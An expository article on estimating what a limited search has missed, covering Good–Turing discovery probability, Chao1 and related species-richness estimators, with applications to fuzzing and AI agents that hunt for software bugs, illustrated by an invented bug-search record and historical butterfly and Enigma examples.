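# Estimating what a limited search has not found: unseen species, undiscovered bugs and untested AI abilities

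## What can be asked about the undiscovered part

The unseen species problem is the statistical problem of using the record of a search that has stopped to estimate something about what the search did not find. Ecologists encountered it in collections of insects, and it has since come up in the study of vocabularies, genetic variation and software. It takes the same form wherever people look for distinct things through a limited number of trials. For example, a software tester might run a program on a million generated inputs before needing the machines for other work, or a company might give an AI agent a thousand sessions to look for security flaws. Each search may stop long before it has found everything, and it leaves a list of what it found and how many times it found each item.

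An invented example will serve for every estimator that follows. A search for bugs in one program consists of 1,000 runs, where a run is a single attempt: one test input, one answer from a model or one agent session. Each run finds at most one bug. In this search 200 runs find a bug and 800 find nothing. Many of the 200 hit bugs that earlier runs had already hit, so they come to only 60 distinct bugs:

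| Times found | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 9 | 12 | 20 | 48 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of bugs | 30 | 12 | 6 | 4 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

A kind is a distinct thing that can be found, which here means a bug and elsewhere a species, a branch of code or a theorem. A kind found exactly once is a singleton, and a kind found exactly twice is a doubleton. Statisticians write f1 for the number of singletons and f2 for the number of doubletons, and continue with f3, f4 and so on. In the example, f1 = 30 and f2 = 12. The table has no column for f0, the unseen count, which is the number of bugs that exist but that no run found.

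The counts in the table result from the search distribution, which gives the probability that the searcher's next run will find each kind. This searcher evidently hits the bug found 48 times easily and seldom hits the 30 singletons. These probabilities depend on the searcher as much as on the program. If only inputs of more than 10,000 characters trigger a bug, a tester that generates inputs of at most 100 characters has zero probability of finding it.

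Most of the information about the kinds a search has missed comes from the kinds it found only a few times. If every kind in a collection has turned up ten times or more, the search is very unlikely to have missed another kind of similar probability. If half the kinds turned up only once, luck largely determined which rare kinds were found, and others like them were probably missed. *STADS* (Böhme 2018) brought the ecologists' estimators into software testing, and its main hypothesis is that the rare kinds already found hold almost all the information about the kinds not yet found.

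### Butterflies and codebooks

The naturalist Alexander Corbet spent two years trapping butterflies in Malaya and caught 620 species, 118 of them once, 74 twice and 44 three times. In the early 1940s he asked the statistician R. A. Fisher how many new species another two years of trapping would bring. *Estimating the number of unseen species* (Orlitsky, Suresh and Wu, 2015) remarks that the question looks unanswerable, because it concerns species Corbet had never caught, for which his table had no column.

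Fisher got round this by assuming a shape for the columns that do exist. *The Relation Between the Number of Species and the Number of Individuals* (Fisher, Corbet and Williams, 1943) gives the expected number of species caught n times as αxⁿ/n, where x is a number slightly below one that depends on the size of the catch, and α is a constant that measures how diverse the fauna is. For Corbet's butterflies, the formula gives about 135 singletons, 67 doubletons and 45 species caught three times, which is fairly close to the actual counts of 118, 74 and 44. The entomologist C. B. Williams used the same curve to look ahead from a light trap at Rothamsted, an agricultural research station in Hertfordshire, which had caught 15,609 moths of 240 species in four years. Williams estimated that catching all 461 species on record for the county would take over three million insects and nearly a thousand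 years. Such a forecast depends entirely on the curve keeping its shape far beyond the data. The curve also rises without end, so it can be used to estimate how many species more trapping would add, but not how many there are in total. Fisher knew that the real total is finite and treated the formula as a good description of a fauna with many very rare species.

Wartime codebreaking raised the different question of how probable each particular item is, even if it has never been seen. Operators of the German navy's Enigma cipher machine picked a group of three letters, a trigram, from a book that listed all 17,576 of them, and then disguised it with one of nine tables. The British obtained the tables but had to work out which one was in use on a given day. According to Zabell, who has reconstructed the statistics of this work, they exploited the operators' failure to choose at random. Each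 table turned an intercepted group into a different candidate trigram, and a table that kept producing popular trigrams was more likely to be the right one. To score the candidates, the codebreakers needed a probability for every trigram, including the many they had never seen. Alan Turing estimated these probabilities from the counts of counts, meaning how many trigrams had turned up once, how many twice, and so on.

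I. J. Good was Turing's main statistical assistant in 1941. *A. M. Turing's Statistical Work in World War II* (Good, 1979) dates these ideas to 1940 or 1941. Secrecy delayed their publication. *The Population Frequencies of Species and the Estimation of Population Parameters* (Good, 1953) presented the method in terms of animals drawn from a population. It credited Turing with the central formula but did not name Good's employer, the British signals intelligence agency GCHQ. Good disclosed the method's use against Enigma only in 2000.

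Good's paper estimates, without a curve like Fisher's, the chance that the next animal caught belongs to a new species. This chance is roughly the number of species caught exactly once divided by the total number of animals caught. For the most part, the paper does not estimate how many species remain uncaught.

### Four questions

Fisher and Good were therefore answering different questions about the same kind of table, and people still run such questions together. Eriksson (2026), in *The Unseen Species Problem Revisited*, stops to separate "how much could one discover?" from "how much will we discover?" because the two are sometimes confused. For a search with a budget, four questions need to be kept apart:

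1. What is the chance that the next run finds a kind not found before? This is the discovery probability.
2. How many kinds remain unfound? This is the unseen count.
3. How many new kinds would a larger budget find?
4. What could a different searcher find?

The discovery probability and the unseen count can differ greatly, because the probability weighs each missing kind by how likely it is to turn up, while the count treats all missing kinds equally. *When To Stop Fuzzing*, a chapter of the online software-testing textbook *The Fuzzing Book*, illustrates this with a simplified simulation of the Enigma codebook. After 2,000 simulated messages, 1,009 of the 17,576 trigrams had appeared, so about 94 percent were still missing. But only 412 of the next 1,000 messages used a trigram that had not appeared before.

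The discovery probability makes sense even if the number of kinds is infinite. *Estimating the size of a set using cascading exclusion* (2025) describes a zoologist on an island that may have infinitely many species, and proves that the chance that the next sighting is a new species can still be estimated accurately from a long enough record.

So a low discovery probability gives a tester only weak evidence that few bugs remain. A hundred thousand bugs, each with a one-in-a-billion chance of being hit by a given input, add up to a discovery probability of only one in ten thousand. Whether such bugs matter depends on how many inputs can be run. According to Böhme, Google's OSS-Fuzz service was generating about ten trillion test inputs a day for more than 50 open-source projects. If each project got an equal share, each of these bugs would be hit roughly 200 times a day.

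Orlitsky and colleagues point out that the question about a larger budget includes the other two as extreme cases. The expected number of new kinds in one more run is the discovery probability, and the number found in unlimited further runs is the unseen count. Between these extremes, the extra runs tend to find the likelier missing kinds and leave the rest. In an example from Eriksson, forensic scientists knew the number of victims of the September 11, 2001 attacks by other means, but still had to predict how many of them they would identify from the recovered remains.

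For somebody deciding whether to pay for more searching, the budget question is usually more useful than the unseen count, and it is easier to answer, at least for modest increases in searching. The world could contain any number of extremely improbable kinds without noticeably changing what a search of 1,000 runs would record. Theorists who want guarantees for the total therefore assume that every kind has some minimum probability. Orlitsky and colleagues note that without this minimum the problem becomes trivial, because no method can do well. Extremely improbable kinds affect a forecast for the next 1,000 runs much less, since they would hardly ever appear in those runs either.

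All of this concerns only the search distribution that produced the record. A different searcher has a different distribution, and the first searcher's counts may contain no information about it. In an early example from the 1943 paper, Williams ran two light traps about 400 yards apart in the autumn of 1933, one in a field and one on a roof overlooking gardens. The field trap caught 929 moths of the family Noctuidae, from 40 species, and the roof trap caught 1,856, from 58 species. The larger catch explains some of the difference in species, but Fisher's constant α, which allows for catch size, was also higher on the roof, at about 11.4 against 8.5, a gap nearly three times its standard error. Williams attributed this to the more varied vegetation near the roof. The field trap's record could help estimate how many more species would come to that trap, but not how many other species keep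 to gardens.

Böhme makes the same point with a net, which does not catch species smaller than its mesh, and restricts every estimate in the framework to what the testing tool can generate. Kinds that a searcher is merely unlikely to find still affect the estimate, because similarly improbable kinds appear among the singletons, but kinds it has no chance of finding do not. So if every bug on record has turned up fifty times, it may be correct to conclude that this searcher has little left to find, even if a better one would find a hundred more bugs in the same program.

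An AI agent may miss things because it is compute-limited, meaning that it would find more with more runs, or because it is capability-limited, meaning that it has almost no chance of finding the missing kinds in any affordable number of runs. A capability-limited agent's successor might find those kinds quickly.

Answering the fourth question requires information from outside the record, and the simplest source is a record from the second searcher. *Estimating the unseen from multiple populations* (2017) uses a hypothetical example in which Corbet had also collected in Brunei and Indonesia and wanted to know how many entirely new species he would find on a trip of six months in Malaya and a year in Brunei. The method extends the forecast from one place to several, but it needs samples from each.

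### Searchers that stay the same and searchers that change

Even for a single searcher, the estimates require that the distribution stay constant during sampling and that each draw be independent of the others. *Statistical estimation for Large Numbers of Rare Events*, a set of University of Pennsylvania teaching notes, states both conditions for Good's result. The invented record above satisfies them by assumption.

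Real collections often violate the assumptions of independence and constancy. Animals that move in herds or swarms are not caught independently, and Eriksson suggests that for butterflies it is more plausible to treat whole days of collecting as independent than single specimens. Similarly, if an agent testing software spends a session trying 500 variations on one idea, it is better to count the session as one run than to count each variation as a run. Conditions can also change during a search. At Rothamsted, they changed from year to year and brought different species of moth within reach of the trap. The moths caught over four years included 240 species, whereas Williams estimated that the same number caught in one year would have included only about 226.

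In software testing, how constant the distribution stays depends on the tool. Fuzzing tests a program by running it on many automatically generated inputs. A blackbox fuzzer generates inputs without using the results of earlier ones. The simplest kind produces strings of random characters, and the millionth string comes from the same distribution as the first, so the constancy condition is met by design.

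A greybox fuzzer records which parts of the program each input reaches. It keeps the inputs that reach new code and alters them slightly to make further inputs. AFL (American Fuzzy Lop) is a well-known example. The method tends to be efficient because a slightly altered copy of an input that reached unusual code is fairly likely to reach unusual code too. But each input the fuzzer keeps also shifts the search distribution, and the resulting error in an estimate is called adaptive bias.

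With a learned policy, a trained rule such as a language model chooses the next run. The agent can read the program's source code, guess where a bug might be, test the guess, and drop that line of attack after a few failures. Its developers may also retrain it on what it has found. Unlike a greybox fuzzer, it doesn't change course by a rule that programmers wrote down and anyone can inspect. By its thousandth run, the agent may be looking in places it had almost no chance of trying at the start, so asking what it would find with a larger budget is close to asking what a different searcher would find.

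## The chance that the next attempt finds something new

The discovery probability is the easiest of the four quantities to estimate when the searcher's distribution does not change. Good's formula, now called the Good–Turing estimate, is f1/n, the number of singletons divided by the number of runs. For the invented search, it gives 30/1,000, or 3 percent.

To see why this works, a tester can remove each of the 1,000 runs in turn and check whether it found a bug that the other 999 missed. Each check imitates making one more run after 999 others, and 30 of the 1,000 checks turn up a new bug, because exactly 30 runs found a bug that no other run found. Mossel and Ohannessian (2015), in *On the Impossibility of Learning the Missing Mass*, note that this makes the estimate a case of leave-one-out cross-validation, a common way of checking a prediction on data held back from it.

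The 800 runs that found nothing belong in the denominator. Dividing the 30 singletons by only the 200 successful runs would give 15 percent, which estimates the chance that a successful run finds a new bug.

The same argument in algebra starts from a single kind that each run finds with probability p. The chance that exactly one of n runs finds it is np(1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹, because any of the n runs could be the one that does, and the other n − 1 must miss. Adding this up over all kinds gives the expected number of singletons, and dividing by n leaves

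E[f1]/n = Σ p(1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹.

Each term on the right is the chance that the first n − 1 runs miss a particular kind and the next run finds it. The sum is therefore exactly the expected discovery probability after n − 1 runs, however many kinds exist and whatever their probabilities.

The tester wants the discovery probability after n runs, which is slightly lower than after n − 1 because the last run may have found something new. McAllester and Schapire (2000), in *On the Convergence Rate of Good-Turing Estimators*, show that the average difference is the expected total probability of the singletons, divided by n. The bias is therefore between 0 and 1/n, and usually much smaller than 1/n. Good's general formula estimates the total probability of all kinds found k times as (k + 1)fₖ₊₁/n. For the singletons in the example, that is 2 × 12/1,000, or 2.4 percent. Dividing this by the 1,000 runs shows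 that the estimate of 3 percent is too high by about 0.0024 percentage points on average. According to *Non-Bayesian Parametric Missing-Mass Estimation* (2021), no estimator can remove the bias completely from a finite sample without splitting the data or drawing more.

The figure of 2.4 percent is also lower than the singletons' share of the runs, which is 3 percent (30 bugs that each turned up once in 1,000 runs). Some of these bugs were lucky finds, so their true probabilities are lower on average than the 0.1 percent at which each turned up. In an extreme case from McAllester and Schapire, every word in a large sample occurs only once. Those words make up the whole sample, yet their total probability is almost certainly near zero.

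In the simulated Enigma codebook of *The Fuzzing Book*, 802 trigrams appeared exactly once in the first 2,000 messages. Dividing 802 by 2,000 gives an estimated 40.1 percent chance that the next message contains a new trigram. The next 1,000 messages contained 412 new trigrams, a rate of 41.2 percent, and luck alone easily explains the difference.

### When the search has found nothing

If all 1,000 runs had found nothing, there would be no singletons and the estimate would be zero, which few testers would believe, so an upper bound is more useful. If each run has probability p of finding a bug, the chance that n independent runs all find nothing is (1 − p)ⁿ. For 1,000 runs and a p of 0.3 percent, this is about 5 percent, and for any larger p it is lower. The tester can therefore say with 95 percent confidence that p is at most 0.3 percent. The exact bound is 1 − 0.05^(1/n), which is close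 to 3/n because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is −2.996. Software testers call p the residual risk when a program has shown no bug so far.

Laplace's rule of succession instead estimates the chance of success on the next trial as (s + 1)/(n + 2) after s successes in n trials. After 1,000 failures and no successes, that is 1/1,002, or about 0.1 percent. The rule assumes that every value of p from 0 to 1 was equally likely before the search, and it averages over those values, weighting each by how probable it makes the record. This result is consistent with 3/n, which is an upper limit rather than an estimate, and Laplace's assumption also gives a 95 percent upper limit of almost exactly 3/n. But the estimate depends on that assumption, which is strange for most software because it implies a 50 percent chance, before any testing, that more than half of all inputs trigger a bug. A common variant,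 the Krichevsky–Trofimov estimator, adds one half to the counts of successes and failures where Laplace adds one, and gives about 0.05 percent. A record with no finds gives little reason to prefer either estimate.

When there are many kinds, Laplace's rule adds one to the count of every possible kind, including those not yet found, so the user must know how many are possible. For the invented search, it gives a discovery probability of 3.6 percent if the program could contain 100 bugs and 47 percent if it could contain 1,000. The Good–Turing estimate doesn't require the number of possible kinds. Han, Niles-Weed and colleagues (2025) test Laplace's rule, among other methods, in *Besting Good–Turing*.

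The 3/n rule is easy to misuse after a search that has found something. It applies only to a class of finds that the tester defined before looking, and the bugs still missing are a class defined by the search's results. None of the 1,000 runs in the example found any of these bugs, so a tester who misapplied the rule would conclude that their combined probability is below 0.3 percent. The Good–Turing estimate is ten times as high. If the tester had decided beforehand to watch for bugs that corrupt memory, and none had appeared, the rule would hold for that class.

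Like the Good–Turing estimate, the 3/n bound assumes that runs are independent and come from an unchanging distribution. Suppose an agent makes 20 different attempts and repeats each one 50 times with trivial changes. If all 1,000 runs find nothing, the evidence is closer to that of 20 runs, and the upper bound on the chance that the next fresh attempt finds something is about 14 percent. The repetition may distort the Good–Turing estimate even more. A bug found by one attempt then appears 50 times in the record, so there may be no singletons left, in which case the estimate drops to zero.

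The rehearsal argument assumes that run 5 is as good a stand-in for run 1,001 as run 995 is, so a change in the distribution undermines it. For example, Avestimehr, Duffy and Médard (2026) argue in *NOVA* that when developers retrain an AI model on its own discoveries, the Good–Turing estimate describes the variety within one batch from the current model, not what remains undiscovered after all the batches so far.

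### How far off the estimate can be

Even when the assumptions hold, luck affects the number of singletons. The estimate adds 1/n for each kind the search found once, while the true discovery probability is the sum of the probabilities of the kinds it missed. If we treat the kinds as independent, which is nearly right, the expected squared error is about (f1 + 2f2)/n², where the doubleton term, 2f2/n², estimates the sum of the squared probabilities of the missed kinds. In the example this is 54/1,000,000, and its square root is about 0.7 percentage points. So the true discovery probability is probably between 1.5 and 4.5 percent.

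That calculation relies on the observed f1 and f2 being close to their expected values. *Minimax Risk for Missing Mass Estimation* (2017) avoids this assumption by bounding the largest average squared error possible under any distribution. That maximum is between 0.608/n and 0.618/n, which for 1,000 runs means a typical error of about 2.5 percentage points. The worst case is very different from the example: for a search of this length, it has about 1,170 equally likely kinds, and those still unseen when the search ends hold about 43 percent of the probability.

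A typical error is still not a guarantee. McAllester and Schapire prove one that holds for every distribution. With probability at least 1 − δ, the discovery probability after n runs is at most

f1/n + (2√2 + √3) √(ln(3/δ)/n).

For 95 percent confidence, δ is 0.05, and the square root for 1,000 runs is about 0.064. Multiplying this by the constant in the first bracket, about 4.56, gives a margin of 29 percentage points. Adding the margin to the estimate of 3 percent gives an upper bound of 32 percent on the discovery probability, with 95 percent confidence.

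The margin is this wide partly because the proof adds up three allowances for bad luck. One, with the constant √3, covers missing kinds whose probability is above 1/n. The other two, with the constant √2 each, cover missing kinds whose probability is below 1/n and the chance that the search produced unusually few singletons. In the example, a tester can get a tighter bound without the theorem. Only 200 of the 1,000 runs found a bug, so by ordinary statistics the next run has at most about a 22 percent chance of finding any bug, and therefore at most that chance of finding a new one.

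McAllester and Schapire also have a bound on errors in both directions, but for 1,000 runs it allows an error of more than 200 percentage points, so it rules nothing out. Reducing the margin to one percentage point with this bound, from 2000, takes about 850,000 runs, which is not many for a fuzzer but far too many for most people who pay for agent sessions. Later mathematicians have tightened such inequalities.

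### Why no estimator works for every distribution

An error of one percentage point hardly matters when the discovery probability is 40 percent, but it makes an estimate of 0.1 percent worthless. Somebody planning a million more runs needs to know whether the chance per run is one in ten thousand or one in a million, so they need a small relative error, meaning the error as a fraction of the true value. Mossel and Ohannessian prove that no estimator's relative error shrinks to zero for every distribution as the search gets longer.

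Their proof uses an example in which two different sets of probabilities can produce the same search record. The rare kinds come in pairs, and each pair has half the total probability of the pair before it. Within a pair, one kind gets a quarter of the probability and the other gets three quarters, but the searcher does not know which is which. If a pair, A and B, has total probability u, the halving means that all the later pairs together also have probability u. Suppose a search has found A and everything in the earlier pairs, but has missed B and everything in the later pairs. If A is rarer than B, the missing kinds have a total probability of ¾u + u, or 1.75u. If A is more common, they have a total of ¼u + u, or 1.25u.

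An estimator uses only the record, so it must give the same number in both cases, and that number will be wrong by a sixth or more in at least one of them. A longer search does not help, because the same problem arises with a later pair. Mossel and Ohannessian show that the chance of such an ambiguous record never falls below 2 in 10,000, and that for any given estimator one can choose the splits so that it keeps failing at longer and longer searches.

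The proof establishes only that the estimator is off by more than one part in 10,000 with a probability of more than one in 10,000. This rules out a method that always works, but it doesn't show that estimates are usually bad. The relative error of the Good–Turing estimate shrinks toward zero whenever the expected number of singletons keeps growing as the search goes on. That number doesn't keep growing in the world of pairs, because only a few kinds at a time are on the border between found and missing. Singletons do keep accumulating when the distribution has a heavy tail, with a great many rare kinds, as in a power law. *On consistent estimation of the missing mass* (Ayed, 2018) shows that for a broad class of such distributions, no estimator can converge appreciably faster than Good–Turing.

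The number of singletons is therefore a better guide to relative accuracy for a tester than the number of runs. The approximate error given earlier, as a fraction of the estimate, is √(f1 + 2f2)/f1. This is about 25 percent for the example's 30 singletons and 12 doubletons. With one singleton and no doubletons, it is 100 percent regardless of the number of runs.

The alternative is to assume more. Mossel and Ohannessian prove that if the probabilities are known to fall by a constant ratio from each kind to the next, estimating that ratio from the data is enough. Fisher's curve for the butterflies similarly relied on extra assumptions.

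### Estimators that improve on Good–Turing

Since the bias is already negligible in most searches, an improved estimator has to reduce the effect of luck. Lee and Böhme (2024), in *How Much is Unseen Depends Chiefly on Information About the Seen*, a paper published at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2025, first show how little there is to gain from removing the bias. They derive an exact series for the expected discovery probability. If f1, f2 and so on stand for expected counts, it begins

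f1/n − f2/C(n,2) + f3/C(n,3) − …

where C(n,k) is the number of ways to choose k runs out of n. The first term is the Good–Turing estimate. The second, for the example, is the correction of 0.0024 percentage points. Only a remainder at the end depends on anything besides these counts, and it shrinks exponentially as the search gets longer. In a test with 100 equally likely kinds and 100 runs, using the whole series practically eliminated the bias but left the mean squared error (the average of the squared errors) the same to three digits, because nearly all of the error came from variance.

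The series is one of many ways to write the same expected value. Others also use the counts from partway through the search, for instance after the first 60 runs, and each version gives an estimator with a different variance. Lee and Böhme choose among them with a genetic algorithm, which randomly changes a set of candidate formulas and keeps those with the smallest predicted error. Predicting the error requires a rough estimate of the distribution, which is based partly on the Good–Turing estimate that the new formula is meant to improve on. Finding a formula took just under a minute on average.

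They tested the method on six artificial distributions of 100 kinds, with 100 samples for each setting:

| Runs in the sample | Mean squared error relative to Good–Turing | Share of samples in which the new formula had the smaller error |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 76% | 89% |
| 100 | 79% | 93% |
| 200 | 87% | 93% |

These figures are for squared errors. The typical error, measured in percentage points of discovery probability, fell by only 7 to 13 percent, and the advantage narrowed as the samples grew. The gain was larger in a test on Australia's population by region. After 50 random draws, the regions not yet drawn held 47.6 percent of the population. The 95 percent range of the estimates was 32 to 64 percent for Good–Turing and 41 to 57 percent for the new formula. But on data from Shakespeare's plays, the reduction in squared error shrank from 29 percent with 100 draws to 2 percent with 500.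 A formula evolved for one distribution can also do badly on another, so a tester would have to run the algorithm again for each search.

Han and colleagues work on the larger problem of estimating the probability of every kind, found or not. Good's general formula can wrongly give a kind that has been found a probability of zero. In the invented search, one bug turned up seven times and none turned up eight times, so the formula puts the probability of the bug found seven times at 8 × 0/1,000. In practice, people smooth the counts first or switch to plain frequencies for common kinds, and they have to choose by hand how to do it.

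Han and colleagues' method replaces these choices with a calculation. It treats the probabilities of the kinds as draws from an unknown distribution and finds the distribution that makes the observed counts most likely. It then gives each kind the average probability, under that distribution, of kinds with the same count. The formula has the same form as Good's but uses fitted values in place of the raw counts of counts. A kind found more often always gets a higher probability, and no found kind gets zero.

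The method did better than a modified Good–Turing estimator on most of the simulated distributions of 10,000 kinds. For power-law distributions, Good–Turing did better on small samples but worse on larger ones. The new method also did better on words from *Hamlet* and the first volume of *The Lord of the Rings*, and on ethnic groups and surnames in the US census. Han and colleagues prove that its error approaches the best achievable at a nearly optimal rate, and that the error of Good–Turing does not. But their bound includes the fourteenth power of a logarithm, so the experiments are better evidence of how the method performs at realistic sample sizes.

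None of this shows that the method would improve on the 3 percent figure for the invented search. Han and colleagues score the whole list of probabilities together and do not report the error in the discovery probability separately. The fit also uses the total number of possible kinds, which a linguist can take from a dictionary but a bug hunter does not know.

One of their experiments suggests that complete data from a similar source can help. They fitted the unknown distribution to the full text of *Hamlet* and used it to estimate word probabilities in 38 other plays from a fifth of each text. This beat the modified Good–Turing estimator on 32 of the plays, and on 18 it beat the same method fitted to the play itself. The distribution fitted to *Hamlet* did not work well for Tolkien. A tester with a complete record from a similar program might be able to use it in the same way, but the experiment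 covered only texts, and the Tolkien result suggests that the two programs would have to be very similar.

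## How many kinds remain unseen

To estimate the number of undiscovered bugs from the 3 percent chance that the next run finds a new one, a tester needs some idea of how likely a run is to trigger a typical undiscovered bug. The best clue comes from the bugs that were found exactly once.

The 30 singletons in the invented search have an estimated total probability of 2.4 percent, or 0.08 percent each. Bugs that never turned up are presumably no more probable, on average, than bugs that turned up once. If every missing bug had a probability of 0.08 percent, there would be 37.5 of them to account for their total probability of 3 percent, and there must be more if they are rarer. So the search has probably missed at least 37 bugs, which would bring the program's total to at least 97.

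The statistician Anne Chao published this estimate, f1²/(2f2), in 1984, and ecologists now call it Chao1. *Thirty years of progeny from Chao's inequality* (Chao and Colwell, 2017) gives the argument above and an older proof that does not need the assumption introduced there by "presumably".

### The proof that it is a lower bound

Let λ be the number of times a search is expected to find a particular kind, which is the number of runs multiplied by the kind's probability. With many runs and a small probability, the number of finds follows a Poisson distribution very closely. The chance of missing the kind is then e^(−λ), the chance of finding it once is λe^(−λ), and the chance of finding it twice is λ²e^(−λ)/2. Adding these up over all kinds gives

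E[f0] = Σ e^(−λ), E[f1] = Σ λe^(−λ), 2E[f2] = Σ λ²e^(−λ).

The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality holds for any two lists of numbers a and b: (Σab)² is never more than Σa² × Σb². For each kind, let a be e^(−λ/2) and b be λe^(−λ/2). Then Σab is E[f1], Σa² is E[f0] and Σb² is 2E[f2], so

E[f1]² ≤ E[f0] × 2E[f2], and therefore E[f0] ≥ E[f1]²/(2E[f2]).

The observed counts give 30²/(2 × 12) = 37.5. For a fixed number of runs, the exact version of the proof adds a factor of (n − 1)/n, which lowers the result to 37.46.

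The inequality holds however many kinds there are and however their probabilities vary. But it concerns expected counts, and a tester has only the observed ones, so the estimate can still exceed the true number by chance. For the example, Chao's formulas give a standard error of about 18 and a 95 percent interval of 15 to 94 missing bugs, or 75 to 154 bugs in all. If there are no doubletons, the estimate divides by zero. A corrected form, f1(f1 − 1)/(2(f2 + 1)), avoids this and gives 33 missing bugs for the example.

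The two sides of the inequality are equal only if every kind has the same λ, which almost never happens. But as Chao and Colwell explain, the estimate is still nearly unbiased if the missing kinds and the singletons have about the same average probability, however much the common kinds differ. For example, a bug that the searcher hits 48 times in 1,000 runs contributes practically nothing to the expected f0, f1 or f2, so its probability hardly matters.

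When the rare kinds differ in λ, the bound can be far too low. In *Better lower bounds for missing species*, Daley and Smith (2016) describe two populations that both produce 1,000 singletons and 500 doubletons on average. From those counts, Chao1 estimates that the search missed 1,000 kinds. That is correct for the first population, which has 2,718 kinds, all with a λ of 1. The second has 4,000 kinds whose λ follows an exponential distribution with a mean of 1, and the search misses 2,000 of them.

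Daley and Smith are mainly interested in immune cells, whose receptors vary enormously in frequency. A sample from a healthy 11-year-old girl contained 992,830 receptor sequences of 705,621 types, of which 603,776 appeared once and 73,628 twice. The Chao1 estimate of the number of missing types is about 2.5 million, but Daley and Smith expect Chao1 to give severe underestimates in populations this uneven.

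The later counts can raise the bound. A 2014 refinement that also uses f3 and f4 adds about 8 bugs to the estimate for the invented search. In *Estimating the number of classes*, Mao and Lindsay (2007) prove that Chao1 is the first of a series of lower bounds that rise toward the truth as they use more of the expected counts. Each further step also makes the estimate more sensitive to chance, so a small record supports only the first few bounds.

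### Other estimators

Chao1 is meant for searches in which each run yields at most one kind. But a single test input can execute hundreds of branches of a program, and a birdwatcher can record a dozen species in half an hour. For such runs, f1 and f2 are the numbers of kinds found in exactly one run and exactly two runs, however often they appeared within a run. With these counts, the formula f1²/(2f2) × (n − 1)/n is called Chao2. Liyanage, Attanayake and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Reliability of Statistical Maximum Coverage Estimators in Fuzzing*, list it among twelve estimators researchers have applied to code coverage.

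The jackknife builds on the leave-one-out check behind the Good–Turing estimate. In the invented search, removing one of the 1,000 runs at random shortens the list by 0.03 bugs on average. If the number of missing bugs is inversely proportional to the number of runs, that drop implies that about 30 bugs are still missing after 1,000 runs. This matches f1, so the first-order jackknife adds f1 to the number of kinds found. The second-order jackknife assumes a slightly more complicated relationship and adds 2f1 − f2, which is 48 here.

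Coverage-based estimators start from the share of finds that belong to known kinds. In the example, a successful run has an estimated 15 percent chance of finding a new bug, so that share is 85 percent. If every bug were equally likely, the total would be 60/0.85, or about 71. They aren't, so the estimators raise the figure with a correction based on how unevenly the finds are spread. Applying this correction to the whole record gives 227, largely because one bug was found 48 times, and that count has little to do with how many rare bugs exist.

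ACE, the abundance-based coverage estimator, avoids this by applying the calculation only to kinds found ten times or fewer. *Estimating species richness* (Gotelli and Colwell, 2011) gives the formula, along with a version called ICE for runs that yield several kinds. In the example, 57 bugs each turned up ten times or fewer. They account for 120 runs, 30 of which found singletons, so the coverage is 75 percent. Dividing 57 by 0.75 gives 76. The correction for unevenness adds 22 and the three common bugs add 3, for a total of 101.

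Chao and Colwell publish full counts for birds at two sites in Barrington Tops National Park in Australia, from 12 half-hour observations in the north and 17 in the south. Mao and Lindsay provide counts for 2,586 gene fragments, which came from 1,825 different genes. The estimators give these totals:

| | Invented search | Birds, north | Birds, south | Genes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kinds found | 60 | 27 | 38 | 1,825 |
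| First-order jackknife | 90 | 35 | 49 | 3,259 |
| Chao1 or Chao2 | 97 | 36 | 46 | 5,889 |
| ACE or ICE | 101 | 36 | 49 | 6,645 |
| Second-order jackknife | 108 | 40 | 53 | 4,440 |

The bird estimates differ by at most seven species at each site. This agreement is weak evidence that any of them is right, because they all rely on the same few rare species and nobody knows the true totals.

Mao and Lindsay compared estimators on the gene data by fitting a distribution to the counts and treating it as the truth, which made the true total about 7,430. Chao1 fell short of this by about a fifth. The simple coverage estimate gave about 4,100 without a correction for unevenness and about 10,000 with a correction applied to the whole record. Another estimator, based on the kinds found more than once, gave a negative total. ACE came closest of the estimators in the table, but this is one dataset, and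 its true total comes from a fitted distribution.

The jackknife could not have reached the true total for the genes, which was four times the number found. Its first-order version can at most double the number of kinds found, and its second-order version can at most triple it. The jackknife can also overestimate. If 100 equally likely kinds have each turned up three times on average, about 5 will be missing and 15 will be singletons, so the first-order version estimates 15 missing kinds, while Chao1 estimates 5. Chao1 is safer for a tester who wants a minimum, because apart from luck it errs only by being too low.

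### Why there is no upper bound

Suppose the program in the example contains another 10,000 bugs, each with a one in 100 million chance of being found in any given run. In 1,000 runs, the expected number of times any of them is found is 0.1. About nine in ten such searches would find none of them and produce the same table as before. On average, the number of singletons would rise from 30 to 30.1 and the number of doubletons would hardly change, so Chao1 would rise by about a quarter of a bug.

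The true number of missing bugs has gone up by 10,000, but the discovery probability has gone up only from about 3 percent to 3.01 percent. An estimate of the discovery probability is therefore almost as accurate as before, while an estimate of the count is now wrong by a factor of hundreds. Finding half of the extra bugs would take about 69 million runs.

The same construction shows that no method can give a reliable upper limit. Suppose a method usually gives a limit of 500 bugs for records like this one. Adding 10,000 sufficiently rare bugs to the program would leave the records practically unchanged, so the method would still usually give 500 and be wrong. The same argument works against any higher limit if we add more bugs and make them rarer.

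Mao and Lindsay prove a general version of this for the odds that a search misses a kind. An upper limit that is right 95 percent of the time for every possible distribution must be infinite at least 95 percent of the time. Lower limits do not have this problem. Good had made the point informally, and they quote his opinion that one can usually estimate only a lower bound, because there may well be "a very large number of extremely rare species".

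A tester can put an upper bound on the number of missing bugs by assuming, as theorists do, that every bug has some minimum probability. If that minimum is one in 10,000 per run and the missing bugs' probabilities add up to 3 percent, at most 300 bugs are missing. But the bound depends on the assumed minimum, and lowering that minimum to one in 100 million raises the bound to three million.

Even if every kind has some minimum chance of being found, the data may not determine how many kinds there are. Biologists face this problem when they estimate the size of an animal population by trapping and marking animals on several occasions. Each animal corresponds to a kind, and some are much harder to catch than others. Huggins (2001), in *A note on the difficulties associated with the analysis of capture-recapture experiments*, concludes that the population size is then not identifiable without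 further conditions. Populations of different sizes can produce the same distribution of records, so no analysis of the counts can tell them apart. Huggins considered whether assuming a minimum chance of capture would be enough, but left the question open.

*Individual heterogeneity and identifiability in capture–recapture models* (Link, 2004) shows that populations with different numbers of uncaught animals can produce the same pattern of captures. In one imaginary population, the chance of catching an animal on a given occasion varies evenly across animals from about 1 percent to 76 percent. In another, every animal belongs to one of three groups, with chances of 16, 45 and 69 percent. Every animal in both populations has at least a 5 percent chance of being caught at least once in six occasions. Among the animals caught, the expected proportions caught once, twice and so on up to six times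 are identical in the two populations. Yet if 100 animals have been caught, the first population implies that 22 remain uncaught and the second implies 15.

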